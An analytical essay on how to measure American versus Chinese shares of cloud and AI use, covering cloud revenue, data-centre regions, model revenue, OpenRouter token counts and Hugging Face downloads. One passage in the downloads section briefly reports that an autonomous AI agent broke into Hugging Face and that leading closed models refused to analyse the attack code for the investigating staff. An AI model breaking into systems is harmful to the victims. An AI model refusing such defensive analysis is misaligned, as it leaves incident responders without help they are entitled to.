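The most widely quoted shares come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm in Nevada. Its *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) measures what businesses spend on basic computing and storage, platforms for building software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer. According to TechInsights' *Cloud Infrastructure Services*, the research covers more than 120 providers.

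Synergy publishes its estimates after most of the big providers have reported their earnings. It can't just copy the reported figures, because companies define their cloud business differently. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives both Synergy's shares and the companies' own revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Google reported $30.7 billion, which is 18 percent of Synergy's $168 billion total, but Synergy put Google's share at 16 percent. Synergy must have left out roughly $4 billion of Google's reported revenue, probably from office software, which Google counts as cloud revenue although it isn't infrastructure.

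Other researchers define the market differently. For the third quarter of 2025, Synergy gave Amazon, Microsoft and Google 29, 20 and 13 percent of it. Cyprus Mail's *Cloud market grows 25 per cent as enterprises move beyond AI pilots* (2025) gave them 32, 22 and 11 percent, figures that apparently come from the research firm Omdia. Amazon's cloud revenue that quarter was $33 billion. If all of it counted towards the 32 percent, the whole market was about $103 billion and Google's part about $11 billion, compared with about $14 billion by Synergy's figures. Because all three companies are American and their combined share differs by only three or four points, the choice of researcher affects a national share less than a company's.

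Synergy Research Group also changes its methods, so a sudden change in a company's share may reflect a new method rather than a change in customer spending. In a footnote to *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*, for example, Synergy announced a new way of treating Microsoft.

Spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 55 percent higher than a year earlier. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 61 percent of it, down from 63 percent in the second quarter, when the market was $143 billion. Alibaba had 4 percent, and Huawei and Tencent about 1 percent each. Grouping all the companies that Haranas lists by nationality gives rough national shares:

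| Provider's nationality | Companies and their shares (percent) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| American | Amazon 26, Microsoft 19, Google 16, Oracle 4, SpaceX 3, Anthropic 2, CoreWeave 2, Salesforce 2; Akamai, Databricks, IBM, OpenAI and Snowflake about 1 each | about 79 percent |
| Chinese | Alibaba 4; Baidu, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Huawei and Tencent about 1 each | about 10 percent |
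| German | SAP about 1 | about 1 percent |
| Unknown | Smaller providers | about 10 percent |

The Chinese total is loose, because six companies with about 1 percent each could add up to anything from 3 to 9 percent.

Synergy sells breakdowns by region and country to subscribers, but its free releases include only some of these figures. In the second quarter of 2026, the fastest-growing large markets included India, Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia, and the American market was far bigger than the whole Asia-Pacific market. ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026) reports that the United States accounted for 44 percent of the world market in the third quarter.

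That last number allows a rough estimate of American providers' share of the market abroad. They hold about 79 percent of the world market, of which customers in the United States account for 44 percent and customers elsewhere for 56 percent. Even if American providers supply every customer in the United States, their sales abroad must make up at least 35 percent of the world market, which is at least 62 percent of the market outside the United States. If Chinese providers earn nearly all their revenue at home and foreign companies earn little in China, the Chinese market is about 10 percent of the world total, and American companies hold about three quarters of the market outside both countries.

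CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites the three largest companies' share of cloud revenue, which is more than half, as evidence of American superiority in digital infrastructure. Cloud revenue is good evidence for that claim but much weaker evidence about who supplies the world's AI.

### Why cloud revenue is a weak measure of AI use

Most cloud revenue still comes from ordinary computing, such as websites, databases and storage. Two of Synergy Research Group's figures for the second quarter of 2026 set an upper limit on AI's share. The market grew by $43 billion in a year, and services specific to generative AI grew by 165 percent. If those services had produced all of the market's growth, they would have grown from $26 billion to $69 billion, or 48 percent of the market. Their actual share is lower because other services also grew.

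The share of cloud revenue that comes from AI also varies between companies. At Alibaba, AI-related products brought in about a quarter of quarterly cloud revenue ($1.8 billion of $7.1 billion), according to the Chinese financial journalist 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*. Total cloud revenue understates the American share of AI services if AI makes up a larger part of American providers' revenue than of Chinese providers', and overstates it if AI makes up a smaller part.

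A company that runs AI on its own servers for its own products earns no cloud revenue from it. OpenAI rents most of its computing, so ChatGPT use adds to cloud companies' revenue. Google runs its Gemini chatbot in its own data centres, and most of that work generates no cloud revenue. The list of cloud providers omits Meta, one of the five hyperscalers that own most of the world's AI chips, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok and the popular chatbot Doubao.

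Synergy may also count some money twice, because it lists Anthropic as a cloud provider and Anthropic rents computing from other providers on the same list. Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $100 to use its models through the API, and Anthropic pays Amazon $40 for the servers. The bank has spent $100, but the two companies' revenues add up to $140. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 6 percent of the market Synergy measures. But much of that paid for training and consumer products. Synergy credits Anthropic with only about $3 billion of cloud revenue, so the overlap can't exceed about 2 percent of the market.

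An analyst who adds cloud revenue to model revenue runs a bigger risk of double counting. In October 2026 Amazon began selling access to GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and agreed to share the revenue. A customer's payment then appears in Amazon's accounts as American cloud revenue, and part of it appears again in Zhipu's as Chinese model revenue.

Price differences distort the shares most. 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) reports Rhodium Group estimates that a standard task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on most leading Chinese models and about $2 to $4 on the strongest versions of Anthropic's Claude.

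Suppose one cloud company completes a million tasks with a Chinese model at $0.25 each, and another completes a million with Claude at $3 each. Each handles half of the tasks, but the first earns $250,000, less than 8 percent of the combined $3.25 million in revenue. Its revenue share would be 20 percent with the smallest price gap in Rhodium's ranges ($0.50 against $2) and 1 percent with the largest ($0.04 against $4).

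Prices per task are a better basis than prices per token for converting revenue into use, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same job. The gap can look even larger in prices per token. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.8, at $25, a ratio of 89 to 1, but the first is a budget model and the second a flagship.

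### Counting cloud regions

Unlike revenue, counts of data centre regions aren't affected by prices. The best-known count, an Oxford Internet Institute study by Hawkins and colleagues, covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. The researchers chose those three places because they account for 78 percent of global spending on cloud infrastructure, according to ITPro.

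The method comes from *Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier paper by the same team, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins. The researchers list the regions in which each company sells computing and check which accelerators customers can rent there. The study's 132 regions with accelerators were in 33 countries, ITPro reported, and 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training models. In their other 93 regions, the nine companies sold only ordinary computing, so counting all regions would greatly exaggerate how widely AI computing is available.

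The sample includes three providers from each place, which gives Europe more weight than its companies have in the market. It leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave and other American companies, as well as data centres that companies run only for their own use, such as Meta's. The count dates from 2025, so it excludes data centres built since then.

A more basic problem is that a region with a thousand chips counts the same as one with a million. The United States had only a few more regions with accelerators than China, but it had about seven times as much AI compute according to Epoch AI's customs estimate, or about six times as much per region. The real ratio per region could be quite different, because the customs estimate includes many data centres outside the study, but the two countries are clearly further apart in compute than the region count suggests.

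Europe has a high count of data centre regions because cloud companies often build separate regions in neighbouring countries so that customers can keep their data under national law. The same number of chips is therefore split into more regions in a continent of many states than in one large country.

American and Chinese cloud providers look fairly well matched in the developing world by the location of their data centre regions. The companies' published region lists show that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Huawei all have regions in Southeast Asia, the Gulf, Africa and Latin America. Alibaba and Tencent are strongest in Southeast Asia.

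Rhodium Group judges that Chinese providers have been almost completely sidelined in AI cloud markets abroad. Huawei reportedly tried to export small numbers of its Ascend chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but these efforts failed under the threat of American retaliation. A Huawei data centre region abroad may therefore provide plenty of storage but very few AI services. American AI companies also spent ten times as much as Chinese ones on data centre infrastructure in 2025. The gap may be narrowing, since Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) forecasts Chinese AI investment of $139 billion in 2026, or 17 percent of the roughly $800 billion expected in the United States. However, the two figures come from reports that cover different sets of companies, which may explain part of the apparent narrowing.

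A cloud region can serve users in other countries. A firm in Laos can send its requests to a data centre in Singapore, and most countries had no region with accelerators. Region counts help identify which governments have AI chips within their jurisdiction and which foreign companies operate those chips, but they give almost no information about how much AI people use or whose AI they use.

### Comparing revenue from AI models

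Model revenue is a closer measure of AI use than cloud revenue because it excludes ordinary computing. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The comparison uses annualised revenue, which is normally a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. According to 张, Anthropic had about $65 billion and OpenAI $40 billion, for a total of $105 billion. The six Chinese firms had a total of $11 billion: ByteDance had about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Zhipu $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion.

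The 10 percent figure is a ratio between two groups of companies, not China's share of the world's AI revenue. The American group leaves out Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the Chinese group leaves out Tencent and Baidu.

In September, Rhodium Group published a very similar estimate of $10.7 billion, which covered the same six firms and the video company Kuaishou. The two estimates are close for most companies, but they probably rely on many of the same disclosures and press reports, so each is only weak confirmation of the other. They differ by a factor of two on DeepSeek, for which Rhodium's lower figure was $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

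Revenue is growing so quickly that figures from different months are hard to compare. Rhodium's Chinese figures come from different months between March and August 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Zhipu's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). At that pace, revenue more than doubles between March and August, so comparing a Chinese figure from March with an American one from August would make China look much further behind than it was.

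The definition of AI revenue affects the ratio too. For ByteDance and Alibaba, Epoch AI counts mainly what customers pay to use models through the cloud. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) says the two figures include cloud computing and related businesses, but that can't be right for Alibaba, whose cloud business earns $7.1 billion in one quarter. The products Alibaba itself classes as AI-related earn $1.8 billion a quarter, or $7.3 billion a year. Using this annual figure instead of Epoch AI's $2.4 billion would raise the six firms' total to about $16 billion, and the ratio from 10 to 15 percent. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* explains that Chinese developers depend less than their foreign rivals on subscriptions and API fees, and more on cloud platforms, project contracts and sales of computing. A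 narrow definition of model revenue therefore leaves out a larger share of China's AI income than of America's.

Even if the 10 percent revenue share were measured perfectly, Chinese models could still be used very heavily. At the prices in the earlier example, the Chinese firms' $11 billion pays for 44 billion tasks at $0.25 each, while the other $105 billion pays for 35 billion tasks at $3 each, so the Chinese firms would handle 56 percent of the tasks. With the smallest price gap in Rhodium's ranges they would handle 30 percent, and with the largest 91 percent. These figures are too high to use as estimates, because OpenAI and Anthropic also sell cheaper models, which brings their average price below that of the strongest versions of Claude. But the range is so wide that revenue alone isn't enough to determine which country's models handle more tasks.

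ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, is an example of heavy use at low prices. It handled 49.5 percent of the tokens that models processed on China's public clouds in 2025, but earned only about $221 million from the service that year. That is less than 1 percent of the $30 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by the start of 2026.

Much of the spending on Chinese models never reaches their developers. Cloud platforms that host open-weight Chinese models usually pay the developer nothing, as 虎嗅网 notes. Epoch AI estimates that only about 8 percent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek, 张 reports. If that held for all of DeepSeek's roughly $1 billion in revenue, customers would be spending more than $12 billion a year on its models, which is more than the six Chinese firms' combined revenue. That figure is a big extrapolation from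 one uncertain percentage. Still, an estimate of Chinese models' share of spending should include payments to other hosts, many of them American, which a comparison of developers' revenue leaves out. Self-hosting produces no model revenue for anyone.

Revenue also doesn't count free use, though this omission doesn't obviously favour one country. About 6 percent of the users of MiniMax's apps paid in the first nine months of 2025, and about 5 percent of ChatGPT's users did. Subscription prices differ more, with Zhipu's chatbot costing about 79 yuan ($12) and ChatGPT Plus costing $20. ByteDance also earns money from AI through advertising. Makers of AI-generated short dramas have spent up to 120 million yuan ($18 million) a day promoting them on its platforms, and the comparison of AI revenue excludes this spending.

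Licensing could soon change the ratio without any change in use. When Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it required companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year to sign a commercial agreement. It is reportedly seeking up to 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3. Moonshot may struggle to enforce the licence, partly because American copyright law may not protect model weights. But if the three companies do pay, the fees will add to Chinese AI revenue.

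## Reading token traffic on routing platforms

Revenue is a poor guide to which country's models are used more, because Chinese and American prices differ so much. Token counts avoid this problem, but most companies that run models publish only an occasional total, if anything. OpenRouter, an American routing platform, publishes regularly updated figures for individual models, and many claims about which country's models the world uses rely on these figures.

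### How OpenRouter works and what it counts

A developer using OpenRouter opens one account and sends every request to one API, naming the model that should answer. OpenRouter forwards the request to a company that runs the model, passes back the answer and deducts the price from the developer's credits. OpenRouter adds no markup to the provider's price but charges a 5.5 percent fee on credits. Developers can also connect their own accounts with model providers and pay OpenRouter only above a monthly allowance. Either way, switching to another company's model usually means changing a name in the code rather than signing a new contract.

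OpenRouter's public charts rank models by tokens but calculate companies' market shares from requests, and neither chart measures users or spending. Journalists calculate the national totals reported in the press by adding up the tokens of Chinese and American models. They classify each model by its developer's nationality, regardless of who runs it.

### The study of 100 trillion tokens

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter over about two years, and focuses on the 13 months to November 2025. Three of the five authors work at OpenRouter and two at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in it. The records cover billions of requests but don't include their text. To find out what people used the models for, the researchers relied on an automatic classifier that OpenRouter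 runs on about 0.25 percent of requests.

The researchers assigned each user to a country by the account's billing location, which they consider more reliable than internet addresses. This can put users in the wrong country when a company pays for staff in several countries from one account, or when someone else handles the billing. By this method, the United States accounted for 47 percent of tokens, Singapore for 9, Germany for 8 and China for 6. Singapore has only about six million people, so many of its accounts probably serve users elsewhere, perhaps including some in China. The geographic tables also conflict slightly, since the United States and Canada together have 49.1 percent of tokens in the country table, but all of North America has only 47.2 percent in the continent table.

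The researchers classified models by the developer's location and counted mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan as Chinese. Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2 percent of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. They averaged about 13 percent over the year, compared with 13.7 percent for open-weight models from elsewhere and 70 percent for closed models from outside China. Closed Chinese models presumably handled most of the remaining 3 percent or so.

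The 13 percent is an average of weekly shares, so a quiet week in 2024 counts as much as a busy one in late 2025. Adding up tokens over the whole period gives a higher figure. Open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot processed 23.3 trillion tokens over the 13 months. If all models processed about 100 trillion in that time, the Chinese open-weight share was about 23 percent. Another 1.1 trillion tokens went to models from TNG, a German firm that builds on DeepSeek's models, and an analyst could reasonably count those as German or Chinese.

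Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that data from one platform gives only a partial view and omits much business use, companies' internal systems and self-hosted models. They still call OpenRouter representative of how people use language models. That claim is hard to accept because roleplay, such as interactive fiction and games, made up about half of the tokens that open-weight models handled.

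A single customer has moved a platform-wide figure at least once. Aubakirova and colleagues found a jump in May 2025 in the share of tokens from requests in which a model used an outside tool, such as a search engine. The online version of their study attributes most of the jump to "one sizable account". The case concerns tool use rather than national shares, and the platform was far smaller then. But OpenRouter's rankings don't show how many customers a model's tokens come from, so similar distortions in a country's share would be hard to spot.

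### The arithmetic behind the weekly headlines

OpenRouter's weekly traffic has grown since the study ended, from 7.18 trillion tokens in the week of November 24, 2025, to 235 trillion in the week to December 6, 2026. According to *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (刘, 2026), Chinese models handled 135.4 trillion tokens in that latest week and American models 21.3 trillion. It was the 32nd week in a row in which such a count put China ahead.

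*Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported 172 trillion tokens for an earlier week, October 5 to 11. Chinese models accounted for 86.74 trillion and American models for 18.97 trillion. China's share was 50 percent of all tokens but 82 percent of Chinese and American tokens combined. The figures differ because 66 trillion tokens, or 39 percent of the total, were attributed to neither country.

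Models from other countries can't explain such a large remainder. Chu took the figures from China's National Business Daily, where 宋 (2026), in *再度包揽全球前五！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增长50.96%*, assigned a country only to the models on OpenRouter's chart. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives totals for a later week that cover the top nine models. The October numbers also fit a top nine. The five leading models were all Chinese and handled 81.8 trillion tokens, which leaves 4.9 trillion of the Chinese total. One more Chinese model in ninth place would account for that amount, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was eighth with 5.0 trillion.

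Counting more models narrows the gap between China and the US. *周Token消耗榜丨阶跃星辰冲进前四* (张, 2026) put the total for the top 20 models in the same week at 98.3 trillion Chinese tokens and 33.0 trillion American ones. The extra 11 models added 14.1 trillion American tokens but only 11.5 trillion Chinese ones, so the ratio of Chinese to American tokens fell from 4.6 to 3.0. The ratio fell because American use is spread over more models, with three generations of OpenAI's GPT in the top 20 at once.

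Moving the cutoff by even one place can change the result. For November 23 to 29, *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (宋, 2026) counted nine models and found that Chinese use was 11.9 times American use. *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (刘, 2026) counted ten and got 9.1 times. The tenth model was American and had 4.33 trillion tokens, only slightly fewer than the 4.37 trillion of the ninth, which was Chinese. Including the tenth model also changed the week's fall in American use from 27 percent to 5 percent.

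These totals prove a Chinese lead only if Chinese models have more than half of all tokens, since the unassigned tokens could all be American. The October count narrowly passes this test, but the count for September 7 to 13 does not. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models handled 61.2 trillion of that week's 127 trillion tokens, or 48 percent, and American models handled 21.8 trillion. American models would have needed about 90 percent of the 44 trillion unassigned tokens to catch up, which is very unlikely. China's unbroken run of weekly leads is therefore probable, but the published totals don't prove it for every week.

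Figures for June 2026 allow a rare check on the unassigned tokens. *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑* (宋, 2026) cites the research firm Exponential View's finding that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 72 percent of OpenRouter's token traffic in June 2025 to 33 percent in June 2026. 宋's count for June 22 to 28 gave all American models 4.25 trillion of 46.7 trillion tokens, or 9 percent. If the 33 percent refers to tokens rather than requests, which is unclear from the Chinese wording, the short list missed nearly three quarters of those three companies' traffic. In that case, American models received at least 33 percent of tokens, and the real ratio of Chinese to American tokens can't have been much above 2 to 1, compared with 4.8 to 1 in the headline figures.

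The following table gives the range of possible Chinese shares for each count. The share is lowest if every unassigned token was American or from a third country, and highest if every one was Chinese.

| Week in 2026 | Chinese tokens (trillions) | American tokens (trillions) | All tokens (trillions) | Lowest Chinese share | Highest Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 22–28 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 46.7 | 44% | 91% |
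| September 7–13 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 127 | 48% | 83% |
| October 5–11, top nine | 86.7 | 19.0 | 172 | 50% | 89% |
| October 5–11, top 20 | 98.3 | 33.0 | 172 | 57% | 81% |
| November 23–29, top ten | 165.9 | 18.3 | 252 | 66% | 93% |
| November 30–December 6, top ten | 135.4 | 21.3 | 235 | 58% | 91% |

The June and October data allow a better guess. The three American companies' 33 percent share in June implies that about half of the unassigned tokens were American. In October, American models had 47 percent of the tokens in places 10 to 20. If half of the unassigned tokens in the latest week were also American, American models handled about 60 trillion tokens, or 26 percent of the total. Chinese models handled between 58 and 74 percent, depending on how many of the remaining tokens were theirs. That is still a large lead, at two to three times the American total, but smaller than the 6.4 times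 that 刘 reported for the top ten.

Weekly changes are even less reliable than weekly levels. In the October week, the Chinese total rose by 51 percent, or 29 trillion tokens, while the platform's whole traffic grew by only 6 trillion. Most of the increase must therefore have come from traffic that was attributed to other models, or to no country, the week before. One likely source is Space Bunny Alpha, a model from an anonymous developer, which topped the previous week's ranking and then fell to tenth.

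*Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (陈, 2026) reports that Space Bunny Alpha handled nearly 14 trillion tokens within days of its release in September, about as many as all the American models on that week's chart combined. Some testers suspected that it came from MiniMax, but neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter confirmed this, and the Chinese total excluded the model. 张 suggests another possible source of the October increase. DeepSeek had redirected requests for its older V4 Pro model to V4.1 Flash, which led the ranking. If V4 Pro had been too low on the list to count, the redirection would have raised China's total without anyone using Chinese models more.

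Figures for particular groups of customers are harder to check. Chinese models reportedly handled 4.5 percent of the tokens that US companies sent through OpenRouter in early 2025 and about 60 percent in July 2026. The model rankings can't confirm this because they don't divide traffic by the customer's country. If it is right, Chinese models' lead on the platform doesn't depend on Chinese customers. Chu cites a CNBC figure of 6 to 13 percent for Chinese models' share of OpenRouter use in February 2026. That is far below the peaks of nearly 30 percent in 2025, so it may cover only some customers or use a different unit.

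### Why more tokens need not mean more use

OpenRouter's request counts are nearly equal for American and Chinese models. In the week to December 6, 刘 reports, the four largest American developers received 46.9 percent of text requests and the four largest Chinese ones 43.9 percent. Other developers received the remaining 9.2 percent, which is more than the three-point gap, so the counts don't establish an American lead. Chinese models are far ahead when usage is counted in tokens, so requests to them must on average be much longer.

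Requests have also become longer across the platform. OpenRouter handled 8.16 billion text requests in the latest week, averaging about 29,000 tokens each. A year earlier, it handled about 1.1 billion requests and 6.18 trillion tokens a week, or roughly 5,600 tokens per request. That is close to the average of just over 5,400 that Aubakirova and colleagues found. The 38-fold growth in tokens therefore comes from a sevenfold increase in requests and a fivefold increase in their average length.

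Much of the extra length comes from agents, programs that let a model work through a task in many steps. A model has no memory between requests, so an agent usually resends the whole history at each step. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of code and instructions and works for 30 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens. Sending the original text 30 times takes 600,000 tokens, and resending the text added in earlier steps takes another 435,000. OpenRouter would count more than a million input tokens, although only about 50,000 tokens of text were distinct.

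Model developers cut the cost of this repetition by caching the results of processing earlier text, and they charge much less when the same text comes back. Soon after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026, Yicai Global reported that about 90 percent of the model's tokens on OpenRouter were such cache reads, priced at roughly 0.6 US cents per million. The model handled 41 trillion tokens in the week of October 5 to 11. If the same proportion and price still applied, about 37 trillion of them were cache reads, for which customers paid about $220,000. Those cache reads would have made up one fifth of all tokens on the platform that week, yet cost less than 12 billion output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5, which charges $20 per million.

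American models serve agents and use caching too, so repeated text inflates both the American and Chinese totals. It probably inflates the Chinese total more, because cheap cache reads attract the customers who resend the most text. A fairer comparison would count new input and output separately from cache reads, but the national totals in the press combine them.

Models also divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of about 75 English words per 100 tokens, but the exact number depends on the model. If one model divides a document into 100 tokens and another into 120, the second appears to have done 20 percent more work. Differences of this size can change the ranking of two models with similar traffic but can't explain a twofold or threefold lead. Models also differ in how much they write, and those that reason at length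 before answering produce many more tokens for the same question.

Free offers can quickly lift a model up the ranking. *DeepSeek一款大模型单周调用量，登顶全球第一* (宋, 2026) reports that MiniMax released M3.1 Flash on October 19, 2026, and that a free version had handled 13.7 trillion tokens by October 25. That put it third and made up 15 percent of the Chinese total. Growth figures in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026) imply that M3.1 Flash was handling only about 0.8 trillion tokens a week in mid-November. If that figure is for the paid version, few of the early users were willing to pay. American companies also gain from free offers. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of one of their charts because it gave away a coding model in 2025, and a free model from Nvidia was in the top nine in November 2026.

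One popular application can also affect national shares. 张 reports that Hermes Agent accounted for 11.6 trillion tokens in the October week, or nearly 7 percent of the platform's traffic. If all its users moved from Chinese models to American ones, China's share would fall by almost seven percentage points. OpenRouter's ranking of applications was very different from its ranking of models. The only Chinese application in the top ten was DeepSeek's, in tenth place with 1.2 trillion tokens.

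### Who buys through a routing platform

OpenRouter's customers differ from other buyers of AI. A company that spent $10 million a year through OpenRouter credits would pay about $550,000 in fees. It could avoid most of that by using its own accounts with providers or by buying from them directly, perhaps at a negotiated discount. Large companies also often prefer to buy AI from the cloud provider that already stores their data. A routing platform is most useful to developers who try many models and switch when a cheaper one appears. These developers probably favour Chinese models more than the average buyer does.

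It is less clear how much price matters to them. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use in 2025. But they compared different models, and the expensive ones were often better, so the result doesn't show how customers respond when one model's price changes. By late 2026, cheap and fast models held most of the top places. DeepSeek raised its prices considerably in August but was still in first place in October, which suggests that customers valued more than its price, or that it remained cheap enough after the increase.

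OpenRouter also misses most AI use inside China, which goes through Chinese companies' own apps and clouds. Accounts billed in China provided only 6 percent of the tokens in the study. The platform probably overstates Chinese models' share of the market outside China, because its customers are unusually keen on low prices, but it could still understate their share of AI use worldwide. The data best supports the narrower claim that developers who can easily choose among hundreds of models now send most of their tokens to Chinese ones.

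### Tokens compared with spending

American models do much better when use is measured in money. OpenRouter publishes what customers spend on different kinds of task, and 刘 reports that software made up 40.2 percent of spending in the week to November 22. Writing code was the largest part of this, at 16.2 percent of all spending on the platform. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of the money in that category, and DeepSeek's leading model received 5.2 percent.

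Their positions were reversed in tokens. Across all tasks that week, DeepSeek's model handled 65 trillion tokens, or 31 percent of the total, while Claude Opus 5.5 handled about 7 trillion, or 3 percent. If each model's share of coding tokens matched its share of all tokens, customers paid about 40 times as much per token for Claude. The real ratio could be quite different, because Claude probably has a larger share of coding than of other work. An August 2026 account reportedly put Anthropic's overall share at about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens and roughly half of the spending. At those shares, Anthropic's tokens would cost about seven times as much on average as other companies' tokens.

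Chinese models also attract high spending. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second in the coding category with 10.1 percent of spending, ahead of Google's best-placed model. Four of the top ten models by spending were Chinese, though the number fell to three a week later.

Neither token counts nor spending measures how much useful work the models did. A customer who pays 40 times as much per token presumably expects better results or expects to need fewer tokens. But the customer may also pay that price out of habit, because of company rules on suppliers, or for lack of time to test alternatives. Spending shares are better for judging which country earns money from AI, and token shares are better for judging whose models process more text. An analyst would want both, along with the number of customers, to judge whose models people rely on more.

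OpenRouter's share of the market is also small when measured in dollars. The title of Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* leaves it unclear whether the $140 million is OpenRouter's own revenue or its customers' spending. If it is revenue, and nearly all of it comes from the 5.5 percent fee, customers spend about $2.5 billion a year through the platform. That would be roughly 2 percent of the $105 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by August 2026.

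### Totals from American companies and other gateways

Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have all announced token totals, but they count different things over different periods. Their announcements from 2025 can be compared with OpenRouter's traffic late that year after conversion to weekly amounts:

| Company and period | What the total covers | Announced total | Tokens per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2025 | All of its products and services | 1.3 quadrillion a month | about 300 trillion |
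| Google, October 2025 | Customers' direct use of its API | 7 billion a minute | about 71 trillion |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Its API | 6 billion a minute | about 60 trillion |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | Foundry, its service for developers | 500 trillion a year | about 10 trillion |
| OpenRouter, week of November 24, 2025 | All requests that it routed | 7.18 trillion a week | 7.18 trillion |

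OpenRouter's traffic was therefore about 12 percent of OpenAI's API traffic and 2 percent of Google's total. The two Google figures differ by a factor of four because the larger one includes Google's own products, such as the AI summaries above search results. OpenAI's figure leaves out ChatGPT, its most popular product. Microsoft's figure is an average over a year of rapid growth, so its traffic at the end of that year must have been well above 10 trillion tokens a week.

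Adding these totals together would count some tokens twice. If a developer uses OpenRouter to reach a GPT model on OpenAI's API, the same tokens appear in both companies' figures. The totals also don't show national shares, because Microsoft's service offers models from other countries, including China.

By December 2026, OpenRouter's weekly traffic was 33 times what it had been a year earlier, and exceeded the combined API traffic that Google and OpenAI had announced in October 2025. Those companies have grown too, so dividing OpenRouter's latest figure by their old ones would greatly exaggerate its importance. But the old figures are enough to refute a common claim. Chu, for example, wrote that AI models worldwide processed 172 trillion tokens in the October week, but Google alone had been processing about 300 trillion a week a year earlier.

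Data from other gateways could show whether the Chinese lead is limited to OpenRouter's customers. Vercel, an American web hosting company, runs a similar service and publishes its own ranking of models. Its customers are mainly web developers, so its shares could differ from OpenRouter's even if both companies count perfectly. If the two rankings agreed, that would be stronger evidence of a Chinese lead among developers who use gateways, though both miss the traffic of companies that buy directly from model providers. Many larger companies run gateway software such as LiteLLM on their own servers. Each can count its own tokens by model, but nobody combines these counts.

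## Using download counts of open-weight models

Routing platforms' counts leave out self-hosting, which the developers of open-weight models can't see either. In 2026, for example, staff at Hugging Face, the New York company that runs the main public library of open-weight models, investigated a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), leading closed models refused to analyse the attack code, so the staff ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. That work added nothing to Zhipu's revenue or to any token ranking. The only public trace of self-hosting is usually the model's download.

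Download counts cover only part of the market because closed models can't be downloaded. In *China's AI Policies*, Jernite, Chen and colleagues counted the developers of models with at least 500 billion parameters as of September 2026. All twelve Chinese developers had released at least one such model openly, while four of the six American developers kept theirs closed. National download shares therefore leave out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which make up most of what American AI companies sell.

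### What Hugging Face counts as a download

Hugging Face stores each model as a folder of files. To avoid counting every file separately, it counts requests for one type of file, usually a small one that describes the model's structure. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that every request for this file counts, even one that asks for information about the file without fetching it. A program that only checks whether its saved copy is up to date can therefore add a download. The public totals also include repeat downloads by the same user. According to its *Publisher Analytics*, Hugging Face offers counts of unique downloaders only as an extra for business customers.

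Much of the repetition comes from automated tests. Software developers often run tests after every change to their code, and each test may request a model again. Developers prefer small models for these tests because they load quickly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, whose tests download Meta's tiny OPT-125M. These downloads raise the American total although hardly anyone uses the model.

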